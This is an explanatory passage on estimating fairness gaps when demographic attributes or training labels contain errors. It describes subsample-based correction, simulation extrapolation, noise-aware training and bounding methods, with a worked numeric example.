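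Barnatchez, Nethery and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible and Efficient Estimation of Causal Effects with Error-Prone Exposures*, also start from a checked subsample, in which the auditor knows both the true and the recorded attribute. Their estimate is

g_true − b × (g_recorded − g_all),

where g_true and g_recorded are the gaps in the subsample using the true and the recorded attribute, and g_all is the gap in all the records using the recorded one. The number b depends on how closely the estimates vary together. For example, suppose the three gaps are 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, and b is 1. The subsample's recorded gap is 0.02 higher than the one in the full data, which suggests that its true gap is also too high by chance, so the estimate is 0.10.

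This method allows the errors to depend on the outcome, which here would be the prediction. It still needs a valid adjustment set, and the choice of people to check must be random or depend only on the adjustment variables. For errors in the adjustment variables, Barnatchez and colleagues point to other methods, including simulation extrapolation, which adds more errors on purpose, measures how the estimate changes, and uses that trend to estimate its value with no errors. To use it in the university example, the auditor would need to know that about 10% of the ages were wrong.

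Adriaensen and colleagues handle errors in training labels by building the error process into training, so that the predictor learns the true outcome while the program compares its output with the faulty label. They used records of 856 students with both real exam results and guesses by annotators whom earlier researchers had primed to underrate boys. Their method predicted the real results better than the other corrections they tried, and came close to the real difference in pass rates between boys and girls. The other corrections wrongly looked better when judged against the biased guesses.

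The method needs the error rates, which a developer can estimate from a small set of records with both true and faulty labels. In simulations, small mistakes in the rates did little harm. Learning the rates and the predictor together from faulty labels alone does not work, because different combinations of the two fit the data equally well.

Sometimes nobody can check even a small sample. For inferred race, Xin and colleagues describe a method that works without a checked sample. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. That assumption would fail for a predictor that reads applicants' names. If the attribute exists only in a separate data set, *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) proposes finding every joint distribution that fits both data sets, which gives a range of possible values for a fairness measure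 instead of a single estimate.
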